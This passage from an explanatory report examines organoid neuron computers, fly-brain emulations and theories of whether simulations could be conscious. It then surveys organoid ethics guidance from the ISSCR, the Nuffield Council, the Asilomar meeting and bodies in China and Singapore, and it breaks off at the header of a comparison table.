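In October 2026 New Atlas published an article headlined *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026). Liu and colleagues at the University of Bristol first reported the Braille experiment in 2025, using FinalSpark's organoids. Unlike the *Doom* system, the experiment gave the organoids no feedback.

A robot arm slid a touch sensor across the 26 Braille letters, 50 times each. Software divided each recording into eight regions and converted each region into pulses for one electrode, with more pulses for stronger contact. It then counted the organoid's spikes over half a second and gave the eight counts to a *support vector machine*, a standard program that learns to sort examples into categories. The program identified the correct letter about 61% of the time from one organoid's response and 83% from three organoids' responses combined,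 compared with about 4% for guessing.

*Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* reports that the program scored 82% when the team also gave it the pulses directly, without any organoid, so the pulses already distinguished the letters before reaching any living cell. A single organoid therefore lost much of the information in the pulses, while three together roughly preserved it.

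The organoids did seem to help when the team corrupted the data. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 83% with three organoids, compared with 55% to 67% for the pulses alone. The tissue was not filtering out noise, because the team corrupted the spike counts after the organoids had responded. Much of the advantage may come from repetition, since three organoids had each responded to the same letter.

### Why a game score says little about risk

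An engineer could make a CL1 much better at *Doom* by improving the encoder without changing the neurons, but this would not make the tissue any more likely to be conscious. A culture that hardly seems to play could also have complex activity that a poor decoder fails to capture.

Consciousness does not depend on a game score under any of the three kinds of theory, so an untrained culture from the same batch would raise almost the same questions as the one in the video.

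Researchers treat flexible behaviour as evidence of consciousness in animals, but an animal's own brain produces its behaviour. With a hybrid system, researchers must first work out which part produced the behaviour. The *Doom* demonstration doesn't provide evidence of the specialised processes that workspace theory requires, but if the cells themselves came to handle many different tasks, that could be such evidence.

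If a culture were sentient, playing badly could be worse for it than playing well. Milford and colleagues suggested that unpredictable feedback might be a mild form of suffering, and a culture that keeps failing receives more of it. Cole's code includes settings that make the pulses stronger or more rapid when an outcome is more surprising. Kagan objects to saying that the cells like or dislike the game. He told Scientific American that the system is not "even as complex as an insect", though a full CL1 has nearly as many neurons as a bee.

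### What outside access changes for oversight

When Cortical Labs launched the CL1, it offered the machine to advanced laboratories that could grow cells, according to ChannelLife US. This was a practical requirement, but it also meant that most users would have trained staff and probably an institution that could review their work. Remote access removes the requirement, and IT Brief Australia reports that the cloud service is now open to the public. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming interface designed for people who are not expert programmers. Customers can now design the feedback that living human neurons receive without having handled cells.

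Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because the donor, the culture and the customer may be in three different countries. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the UK's Human Tissue Act does not cover material grown from human cells outside the body, so local institutions make most decisions with little guidance. A private customer may have no such institution. No specific UK law requires customers to disclose what they do with the neurons, so any such duty would have to come from the company's terms or the customer's employer. Chong knew what the company would do with his cells, but a donor who gave broad consent to research might not expect strangers to rent theirs.

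Renting has one advantage over selling, which is that the provider keeps the cultures and could control how they are used. Cortical Labs says it continuously monitors its cultures' health and performance. A provider could also cap the strength and duration of pulses, keep records for an outside reviewer, and require customers to state their purpose, describe their feedback rule and test their code on the simulator first.

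A company that earns money from access has less reason to impose such limits than an independent body. It also has much less control over machines it has sold. A CL1 can run without an external computer, and a laboratory that grows its own cells could change the tissue, for example by adding brainstem-type cells.

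## Simulated brains, from the fruit fly to the human

People doubt that organoids and neurons on chips, though alive, are organised enough to be conscious. A brain emulation reproduces in software how a particular brain's neurons affect one another. It could have all the organisation of a human brain, but people doubt that it could be conscious without living cells. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, or even a mouse's, but researchers have modelled most of the neurons in a fruit fly's brain and checked the model's predictions against living flies.

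### From a brain to a running program

A program can imitate a person's behaviour without copying their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. The report calls such a model a *simulation*, because it matches only the outputs. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causes that produced them, down to some chosen level of detail. An emulation of the diarist would contain the memory itself, unless the diarist had forgotten it.

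Researchers first record the activity of as many of a living animal's neurons as they can, to learn how each one responds. They then kill the animal, fix its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and scan every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

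Modellers then give each neuron in the map an equation and adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings. Once the model runs, they can connect it to a simulated body. The model's motor neurons move virtual muscles, and virtual sense organs send back signals about the resulting movement, forming a closed loop like DishBrain's.

The hardest choice is how much detail to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out eleven levels. At the coarsest, a model represents only what large modules of the brain compute. At the fourth level, it represents individual neurons and their spikes. The fifth adds the electrical state of each part of a neuron, including its ion channels, and the sixth adds the concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals. The finer levels add proteins and single molecules, and finally quantum mechanics.

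Most experts at the workshop behind this roadmap expected an emulation to need a level of detail between the fourth and sixth levels. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second at the fourth level and 10²⁵ at the sixth, which is ten million times as many.

### A fly's brain as a set of equations

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly simple fourth-level model built from the connectome of one adult female fly. The model contains 127,400 neurons, about 91% of the number in the finished map.

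Every neuron follows the same *leaky integrate-and-fire* rule. It behaves like a leaking bucket that incoming signals fill, and when the level passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the bucket empties. In symbols,

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

where v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. T, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τ, which is 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly an input dies away. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for every inhibitory one. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires.

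According to these equations, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The gap between rest and threshold is 7 millivolts, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire. Since all the neurons are otherwise identical, whatever the model gets right must come mainly from the wiring. Shiu and colleagues took the other quantities from earlier work and tuned only the 0.275.

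They first switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. It fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the 95 types it had ruled out. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, in this experiment and others, 91% were correct. That figure overstates the model's skill a little, because only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for about 87% of them. In the other experiments, the model's accuracy was 84%.

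The model also made a more impressive prediction, about grooming. Two groups of movement-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed it. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect similar effects, but in the model the other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

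The model's neurons fire only when something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. An inhibitory neuron cannot quieten a cell that is already silent, so the model made mistakes about circuits that work by releasing other neurons from inhibition. The model also did badly with a neuron that seems to communicate through neuropeptides, which are slower chemical signals. It leaves these signals out, along with hunger, direct electrical connections between neurons, and learning.

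Even people who think flies are conscious have little reason to think this model is. The strongest sugar signal activated 455 neurons, less than half a percent of the total, and each run lasted one second. This looks much more like a reflex than a broadcast to many specialised processes. A living fly does far more with the same wiring, so these runs do not show that flies lack a workspace.

### Virtual flies with bodies

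In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu now works, presented a fly-brain model with a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. The fly cannot form memories because its activity does not change its synapses. The article also reports "91% behavior accuracy", but this appears to be the earlier model's score on its 164 predictions, which did not measure how well a virtual fly behaves.

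Eon's model has 139,255 neurons, the number in the connectome of the female fly's brain. That map leaves out the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs, so something other than the copied brain must turn its commands into steps. The same difficulty arose with the neurons that played *Doom*, because the software connecting neurons to the world can account for much of a convincing performance.

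A fuller map appeared in September 2026, when researchers published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. Within days or weeks, programmers had made it run *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration, in which a fly plays the rhythm game, said it was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw. Some people had worried that the virtual flies were being tortured. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these models are not conscious.

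Researchers at the Janelia campus in Virginia have since presented a more careful model. The Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes how they reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. They also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they cued the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Anatomy alone did not produce this match, because machine learning helped to fill in what the wiring does not show, but this fly's legs do move through copied circuits.

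### How far away mice and people are

The largest simulation of a mouse's cortex ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. A team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions modelled almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, at roughly the fifth level of the 2008 roadmap. The computer took about half a minute to simulate each second of brain activity. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team inferred most of the wiring from general rules about which kinds of neuron connect, and the model does not copy any particular mouse.

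According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest human map is similar in size, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion.

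An emulation also needs more than a map. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, and they are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Datasets that combine recordings and a connectome from the same animal are extremely rare. Zanichelli and colleagues add that most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires.

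The worm *C. elegans* gives reason not to rely on wiring alone when simulating a brain. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Yet Shiu and colleagues point to evidence that its wiring is a poor guide to how activity spreads through it, because chemicals also carry signals between neurons that share no synapse.

### The case for a conscious emulation

If engineers solved all of this and ran a faithful emulation of a human brain in a simulated body, *functionalists* would say that the emulation had the same mind as the original. They define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury normally causes and that makes a person wince, complain and avoid whatever caused the injury. The emulation would have states that play all the same roles.

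Workspace theory leads to a similar conclusion. If ignition and broadcast consist in what a brain's neurons do to one another, a model that reproduces those effects will also reproduce ignition and broadcast, even if its builders don't know where the workspace is. They could check by disabling the emulation's long-range neurons and seeing whether it lost the ability to talk about what it was looking at. An imitation trained on someone's diary might give the same answers without having a workspace. Someone who accepts workspace theory only for healthy adult humans could still withhold judgement about the emulation, but not because it lacked a workspace.

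David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) gives the best-known argument that copying a brain's organisation would also copy its experience. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers imagines replacing one neuron in a person's brain with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person's behaviour doesn't change. The replacement continues neuron by neuron until the whole brain is silicon.

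If silicon could not support experience, the person's experience must have disappeared as the neurons were replaced. It could have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have ended a full inner life. Or it could have faded. Halfway through, the person might look at a bright red shirt, experience only a dull pink, and sincerely say how vivid the red was. They would be thinking clearly and paying attention, yet would be wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would remain.

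He adds a second thought experiment to address the possibility that the silicon brain has experiences of a different kind. In it, a silicon copy of part of the visual system produces blue experiences where the original produces red ones. Surgeons install the copy next to the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience from red to blue and back again, but the person would never notice, because noticing would require a difference in how the brain was working.

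The argument is persuasive but not a proof, because some people are badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, for example, people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers can reply that brain damage explains these patients' mistake, whereas the person with the chips reasons normally. But an opponent can accept that rational people might be wrong in this way, especially since nobody with a half-silicon brain has ever been studied.

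Chalmers's silicon brain also differs from an emulation. Each of his chips is a separate physical object that affects its neighbours directly. An emulation on an ordinary computer stores each neuron as a set of numbers in memory, and shared processors update the neurons in turn. Chalmers thinks this difference doesn't matter for consciousness if the emulation's states keep the same pattern of cause and effect, but under IIT it is almost decisive.

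### A four-unit network and the computer that copies it

Tononi and Koch concluded that a simulated brain would experience next to nothing. They compare it with a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running it. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on a network small enough for its Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, to be calculated. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures.

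The network has four units, each either on or off, so it has 16 possible states. The computer that simulates it has 117 units. One set of registers holds the network's current state, and a stored program holds a table of which state follows which. A selector looks up the next state, and a clock determines when the registers change. The computer needs eight updates to work out each of the network's steps. Its state then corresponds to the network's, and the two go through the same sequence indefinitely.

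The four-unit network forms a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole scores zero on φ, which measures whether a system is unified. It splits into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

This is because the units in the original network affect one another directly, while in the computer, the register that represents one unit can affect another only through the selector and other shared parts. Marshall and colleagues call these narrow shared routes *bottlenecks*, and the computer is easy to divide at each one. A clock normally creates another bottleneck because it sends signals to the other parts and receives none back, as in the one-way pair of units that scored zero.

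The team then loaded a program for a different four-unit network. This network's causal structure was very different from the first one's, but the causal structure of the computer stayed almost the same. So under IIT, whatever faint experience a computer has depends very little on its software. A data centre emulating a person would have about as much experience as it had when running ordinary business software.

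This demonstration is clear, but its small computer is far from a brain emulation. It looks up each state in a complete table, whereas a real emulation would calculate each neuron's next state from equations. A table for 300 on-off units, about as many as a worm has neurons, would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Marshall and colleagues argue that bottlenecks would break up any conventional computer, however large, and this is plausible given the theory. But nobody has calculated Φ for a machine running an emulation.

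Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, see no reason why a computer's units under IIT must be individual pieces of hardware. A unit could combine many pieces, such as all the circuits that together hold one virtual neuron's voltage. They also question IIT's rule that, among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest score is conscious. Without that rule, an emulation might be conscious at the scale of its virtual neurons, whatever was happening in the circuits.

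Marshall and colleagues did look at larger units, such as whole registers, and reported that the computer's structure still failed to match the network's. Under their rules, a large unit counts only if it is itself unified, and the parts of a computer that stand for one neuron usually aren't. Kanai and Ma's objection is therefore to the rules themselves. They admit they have not shown that the rule about overlapping systems is wrong, and the evidence from sleep and anaesthesia, which is IIT's best support, has little bearing on it.

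### Copying the wiring in hardware

*Neuromorphic* hardware imitates the physical layout of a nervous system. In its purest form, each neuron would have its own circuit and each connection its own wire. The circuits would then affect one another directly, as neurons do, and under IIT the machine could have a Φ close to the brain's. In *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, a talk hosted by a research centre at MIT, Christof Koch concluded that building human-level consciousness requires such hardware.

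If IIT is right, an emulated person could move from a data centre to a neuromorphic machine and go from almost no experience to a rich inner life, while saying exactly the same things before and after. Murray Shanahan used versions of the neuron-replacement story to raise this kind of difficulty in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). IIT's supporters can answer that speech depends on function, while experience depends on physical structure. That answer is consistent, but it means that nobody, including the emulated person, could report the difference.

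Many existing neuromorphic machines would not meet IIT's requirements. On Intel's Loihi chip, each core updates many neurons in turn, and SpiNNaker, a machine built in Manchester, consists of a very large number of small conventional processors. Both share hardware among neurons, as an ordinary computer does. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, has physical analogue circuits for its neurons and is closer to what IIT requires.

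Marshall and colleagues have proposed modelling a neuromorphic computer while it copies a simple network, to see whether the two have similar causal structures. They think the hardware may have a rich causal structure unrelated to the network's, in which case it might be conscious, but not in the way the original was. The calculation will be hard because a neuromorphic machine lacks the bottlenecks that made the 117-unit computer easier to analyse.

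### Searle, Seth and the simulated storm

John Searle used a thought experiment to argue that no program is sufficient for a mind. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back perfect answers without understanding a word. In Searle's view, a computer running a program is in the same position.

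Searle also considered a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, as an emulation would. He replaced the rulebook with a huge system of water pipes, in which each junction stands for a synapse. A man opens and closes valves until the right answer comes out. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the program copies the pattern of firing but not whatever property of neurons produces a mind.

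Functionalists usually answer that the man is only a small part of the system, like a single neuron in a brain, and no neuron understands Chinese either. If the pipes really did copy a whole brain, the entire arrangement would understand Chinese. Searle found this absurd, but our sense of what is absurd is a poor guide to a machine that would need something like a hundred trillion junctions, one for each synapse, and would take an extremely long time to process a sentence.

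Kanai and Ma accept part of Searle's point, that it is not enough for an observer to be able to read a machine's states as if they were a brain's. The states must be real differences inside the machine, and changing one of them must change the others as it would in the brain. A film of a brain and a connectome stored in a file both fail this test. If consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, anything that has the organisation is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma admit that this follows almost directly from their definitions. Still, under their argument, someone who denies that an emulation is conscious has to say which part of the organisation is missing.

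Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that brains are not computers made of meat. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different machines. A brain has no such separation between program and machine, because each spike uses energy and alters the cell that fires, and chemicals spread between cells that no synapse connects. If so, it may be impossible to run the brain's computation outside its tissue. It may also be impossible to build Chalmers's chip, since a chip that did everything a neuron does might have to be another neuron.

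Seth argues that adding detail to an emulation brings it no closer to consciousness, just as adding detail to Searle's simulated rainstorm would not make anything wet. This comparison works only if consciousness is like rain. If it is like arithmetic, simulating it produces it, because a simulated calculator that adds two and two really does add them. Neither comparison shows whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic.

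Kanai and Ma reply to Seth that any biological process that matters can be added to what the emulation must copy. Engineers could give the emulation a virtual metabolism and a virtual body that would die if its brain regulated it badly. Anyone who thinks the pattern of self-regulation is what matters should then take the emulation seriously as a candidate for consciousness. Seth could insist that nothing is really at stake for a virtual body, since the computer doesn't need virtual food. The dispute would then be about whether life itself matters or only its organisation, and no experiment so far bears directly on that question.

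The fly model gives limited support to each side. It predicted a good deal about feeding and grooming without including metabolism or neuropeptides, so software can reproduce some of what a brain does. But its successes were with simple responses, and several of its failures were in places where the missing chemistry seemed to matter. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that functionalists and defenders of biological views both overestimate what the evidence shows. That seems right about emulations, because our knowledge of consciousness comes from living brains, in which the organisation and the biology always occur together.

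### Sandberg's rule

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, suggested in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) that people can decide how to treat an emulation without settling the argument. He proposed assuming that it could have any mental property its original had, because he thought it better to be kind to something that feels nothing than to mistreat something that suffers. An emulated mouse would then get the same care as a laboratory mouse.

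The rule is less demanding in practice than it sounds. A virtual fly would get the same protection as a real one, which is very little, so hobbyists could still make their virtual flies play video games. A virtual mouse would come under the existing rules on animal experiments, including ethics committee review and limits on pain. A human emulation would need the protections that apply to human research subjects, starting with consent. Because the scan would probably kill the person being scanned, that person would have to consent beforehand on behalf of an emulated person who did not exist yet.

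The rule works best for accurate copies. Early emulations of mice or people will almost certainly have faults, and a faulty one might be in a kind of distress that its original never felt, much as a brain injury can cause new symptoms. Someone who asked only what a healthy mouse feels could miss this distress. Researchers could also pause an emulation, restore it from an earlier copy or run a thousand at once. None of this is possible with an animal, and animal-research rules don't cover it.

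Sandberg pointed out an advantage of software: researchers could stop an emulated animal's pain completely, without side effects, by blocking the activity that corresponds to it. If they knew which activity that was, they could run most experiments on an emulated mouse with its pain switched off, and being wrong about its consciousness would do much less harm.

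## How organoid ethics guidance treats these systems

Britain, Germany and the United States have no law specifically for brain organoids. Scientists who grow them follow rules on embryos, human tissue and laboratory animals, along with voluntary guidelines for stem cell research. Since 2025, several groups have written guidance on organoids in particular. They agree that present organoids are very unlikely to be sentient and that somebody should watch for signs of change, but not on what those signs would be. It is often unclear whether their advice applies to neurons on a chip, and none of it covers brain emulations.

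### Reporting, review and prohibition

The best-known guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). They are not law, but university committees use them to judge proposals, funders require or encourage scientists to follow them, and journals check that papers comply. The 2021 edition sorts research by how much review it needs. Scientists need at most to report the least contentious work. More sensitive work needs approval from a specialised committee, and the guidelines forbid some projects, such as cloning a human being.

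Under the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, scientists must report work on organoids in a dish but do not need approval for it, however complex the organoids are, according to the report of the Asilomar Conference. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes the society's reason, that there is currently no evidence of "issues of concern" such as "consciousness or pain perception". The society asks researchers only to be aware that such issues may arise as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together.

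There is no agreement on what would count as evidence of consciousness in an organoid. A committee can consider a rat's flinch as evidence, but an organoid that became conscious might produce only a slightly different electrical recording, and scientists could not tell from the guidelines whether the difference mattered.

Luo and Xie (2025), in *Cerebral organoids and organoid intelligence*, instead describe the 2021 edition as requiring stricter review for organoids with enhanced electrical activity or possible consciousness. The wording that the Nuffield Council quotes does not go that far, because a researcher can be aware of an issue without asking permission. A university could still choose to review such a project, and Luo and Xie are right that the guidelines depend on institutions to apply them.

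The ISSCR had made only three substantial revisions to its guidelines in the 18 years before the Asilomar meeting. The passage the Nuffield Council quotes is from the 2025 edition, so the society still did not require approval for assembloid research, despite the field's growth since 2021. Several participants at Asilomar doubted that a society of stem cell scientists has the expertise to judge sentience.

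Transplants receive more scrutiny because they involve a living animal. In the United States, an animal care committee at the researchers' institution considers how much pain or distress the animal may suffer and when the researchers should end the experiment. It bases these judgements on what it knows about the species. If human tissue can change what a mouse is able to feel, those judgements become less reliable. Some participants at Asilomar therefore wanted reviewers to ask whether a transplant could alter the animal's capacities, and whether monkeys need special protection.

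In a 2023 statement, Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, considered research on organoids in a dish adequately regulated, but recommended continued monitoring and a specialised ethics review for transplants into animals' brains.

The US National Academies published a report on organoids in 2021. Its committee thought organoids were extremely unlikely to become aware or feel pain in the foreseeable future, and advised revisiting the question as organoids grew more complex. However, nobody is obliged to revisit it. The Academies write such reports only when someone funds them, and participants at a meeting at Asilomar thought there might never be another on organoids.

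### Why the Nuffield Council would not legislate yet

The Nuffield Council, an independent British advisory body, published its report in May 2026. It concluded that organoids and assembloids lack the biological complexity that might indicate sentience, which it defines as the capacity for feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. It considers them models of parts of the brain that are not similar enough to brains to need immediate legal protection.

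The Council also argues for waiting because Parliament is slow to change statutes. By the time a law on today's organoids took effect, scientists might be making something quite different, and the law might not cover related technologies that raised the same questions. An early law could also restrict harmless research. But the Council sees a danger in waiting too long, since an alarming experiment could provoke politicians into a hasty ban. It therefore wants the government to prepare options it could use quickly, with non-binding guidance in the meantime.

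British law has already gone further for some animals whose sentience is uncertain. In 2021 a team led by Jonathan Birch reviewed the evidence on crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives against eight criteria covering their nervous systems and behaviour. The review influenced the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which recognises these animals as sentient. The Council cites it as an example of acting under uncertainty. But reviewers could apply only some of the criteria to an organoid in a dish, because it has no behaviour to observe.

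For organoids, the Council proposes a framework for recognising sentience candidates. Researchers whose work had features on an agreed list would have to submit it for ethical review beyond what their institution or funder normally requires. These features alone would not be a reason to stop the research.

The Council suggests paying attention to tissue whose complexity approaches that of a human or a legally protected animal, tissue that could interact with its surroundings through a computer or a body, and tissue that researchers implant in an animal embryo or at another sensitive stage of development. It suggests that some research aims could also prompt review, such as enhancing an animal's cognition or reproducing a response to pain.

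Several experiments already fit parts of this description. Sergiu Pașca's four-part assembloid reproduces the relay of a painful stimulus. The rats that learned to lick for water had received human tissue within a week of birth. DishBrain's neurons moved a paddle and received feedback on the result. If any one feature were enough to require a review, committees would have to examine much current research, including work that the Council thinks is nowhere near creating sentience. Requiring several features together would let a laboratory develop one of them extensively without a review.

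The Council does not choose between these approaches. It calls its list a starting point and wants an alliance of tissue banks, regulators, funders, journal editors and neuroscientists to develop it. The alliance would also have to agree on what "sentience" means for an organoid. Other writers have proposed extending animal-research law to organoids or basing limits on the age of the fetus an organoid resembles, but the Council adopts neither proposal.

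Delaying legislation is safe only if someone notices when it is needed. British scientists currently do not have to register basic organoid research, even with their own institutions. The Council recommends that every university and company keep a log of such projects, and it sees a strong case for a national register. But it admits that no existing body is an obvious choice to run a register and that nobody could compel laboratories to contribute. A company could therefore build a much more complex system without leaving any public record.

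### A permanent watch on the field

In November 2025, Pașca and the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, with 15 colleagues, called in *Science* for "a continuing international process to watch, and to guide" organoid research. The same month, Pașca and Greely brought together more than 70 scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the neural version of workspace theory, attended the 2025 meeting. The conference report followed in September 2026.

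The participants wanted a permanent arrangement partly because of the experience with human embryo gene editing. From 2015 onwards, many organisations held meetings and wrote reports on it, but few still give it regular attention. Organoids will probably be in use for decades. One of the conference's working groups pointed out that nobody knows how much research is under way, because there is no central record.

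Their proposals for monitoring begin with comparisons of organoids to simple animals whose abilities are known. Observers would also track signs such as sustained electrical rhythms, responses to stimuli and evidence that the tissue represents its own internal state. Theorists would try to work out which kinds of neural organisation matter morally. The results would help set *review triggers*, combinations of size, complexity and function that would require scientists to get approval for a project instead of just reporting it.

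According to the conference report, some organoids have as many neurons as a bee, and people increasingly regard bees as potentially sentient. The San Diego organoids produced sustained rhythms in 2019, and DishBrain's cultures responded to stimulation in 2022. A trigger that required only a bee's number of neurons, a sustained rhythm or a response to stimulation would therefore apply to existing systems. A useful trigger would have to specify the kind of rhythm or response and the kind of tissue.

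The conference set no such thresholds. Its report leaves them to a parallel academic discussion and recommends that work on practical guidelines proceed without waiting for the outcome. This is a sensible way to improve donor consent and animal care quickly, but it postpones the question of sentience.

Collins reports in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that many participants at the meeting opposed "bright lines" because prohibitions might block valuable treatments. Patient advocates did not want research to slow down. According to The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation*, researchers at the meeting considered organoids and assembloids still too simple to require immediate action.

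The participants also left open who should oversee the research. They discussed creating a new body and using existing ones such as the World Health Organization, UNESCO or the ISSCR. They generally preferred guidance to binding rules, but scientists could ignore guidance. Journals could refuse papers without proof of ethical review, and funders could attach conditions to grants, but neither would have much influence over a company that publishes little and funds its own work. Countries also disagree about research on monkeys and other primates, which some treat as a national priority and others are banning.

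The report proposes a two-to-three-year process to draft guidelines, set up monitoring and design a permanent organisation. Organoids may change a lot in that time. The first results from the rats with transplanted organoids appeared in 2022, and by 2026 another team had described mice with a mostly human cortex.

### Proportionate precaution in Singapore, early warning in China

*Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, which met in Singapore in November 2024. One of the six joint first authors is Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, which sells neuron computers. The group agreed that an organoid able to feel pain would matter morally for its own sake, but denied that this alone would justify a ban.

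They argue that it would be inconsistent to forbid research on an organoid merely because it might be sentient, when scientists already do harmful research on mice, which are certainly sentient, and on bees, which may be. A ban could also increase suffering if scientists went back to using animals in experiments that organoids could have replaced.

The group sets aside banning both kinds of research, so the argument has little force for anyone who thinks experiments on mice are wrong. For everyone else it is a good argument against a total ban, but it also counts against the present rules. An experiment that would hurt a mouse needs permission from a committee that weighs the harm against the benefit, while work on an organoid in a dish only has to be reported. If a possibly sentient organoid deserves the same treatment as a mouse, it should get the same kind of review, and Ishida and colleagues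 accept this.

Under one proposal, reviewers would apply four tests of proportionality. The research must have an important aim, organoids must be a relevant way to pursue it, no better option should be available, and the methods must not be excessive for the purpose. The closer an organoid comes to sentience, the stronger the justification must be. Research on organoids with no plausible sign of sentience would need no extra restrictions.

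Organoid research does not spare animals entirely, because many laboratories grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumours. One mouse yields enough gel for 64 to 192 organoids, according to the Nuffield Council. Organoids may still reduce animal use overall, particularly if scientists use them to rule out failing drugs early, but transplant experiments create a new demand for animals.

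China's national ethics committee for science and technology issued guidelines on human organoids in April 2025. The Nuffield Council believes they were the first anywhere to focus on organoid research. The guidelines call for ethics committees with relevant expertise and for limits on mixing human and animal cells in transplants. They also ask researchers to look for emerging consciousness by recording the organoid's electrical activity and checking the result against other biological markers. Donors can decide again whether to take part if the research takes an unexpected direction, whereas British donors usually give a single broad consent.

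Accounts disagree on whether the Chinese guidelines ban any organoids. Luo and Xie, who work at a Chinese medical university, write that the guidelines clearly prohibit organoids with "advanced neural functions". Ishida and colleagues mention "complexity caps". The Nuffield Council, which worked from an English commentary, describes no such ban and says the guidelines contain no numerical thresholds. These accounts could all be accurate if the guidelines forbid advanced functions in general terms without defining them. Luo and Xie list missing indicators and unclear terminology among the guidelines' limitations. Such a ban would give a cautious committee grounds to refuse a project, but two committees could easily reach opposite decisions about the same organoid.

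Like the comparison with premature babies, continuous electrical monitoring would not settle whether an organoid was conscious, though a sudden change in its activity would be a good reason to look more closely.

Luo and Xie's own proposals are stricter than most. They would place the burden of proof on showing that an organoid is not sentient, and require enhanced oversight until someone had shown this. They also want specific electrical patterns, such as synchronised firing over long distances, to trigger a review before researchers continue an experiment or discard the organoid. Without an agreed test for sentience, nobody could meet that burden for any living neural tissue, so in practice every organoid that had raised a concern would stay under enhanced oversight permanently.

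### Five systems under the same guidance

The table compares the checks that usually apply to each kind of system now with what the newer proposals would add.

| System | Main checks now | What newer proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
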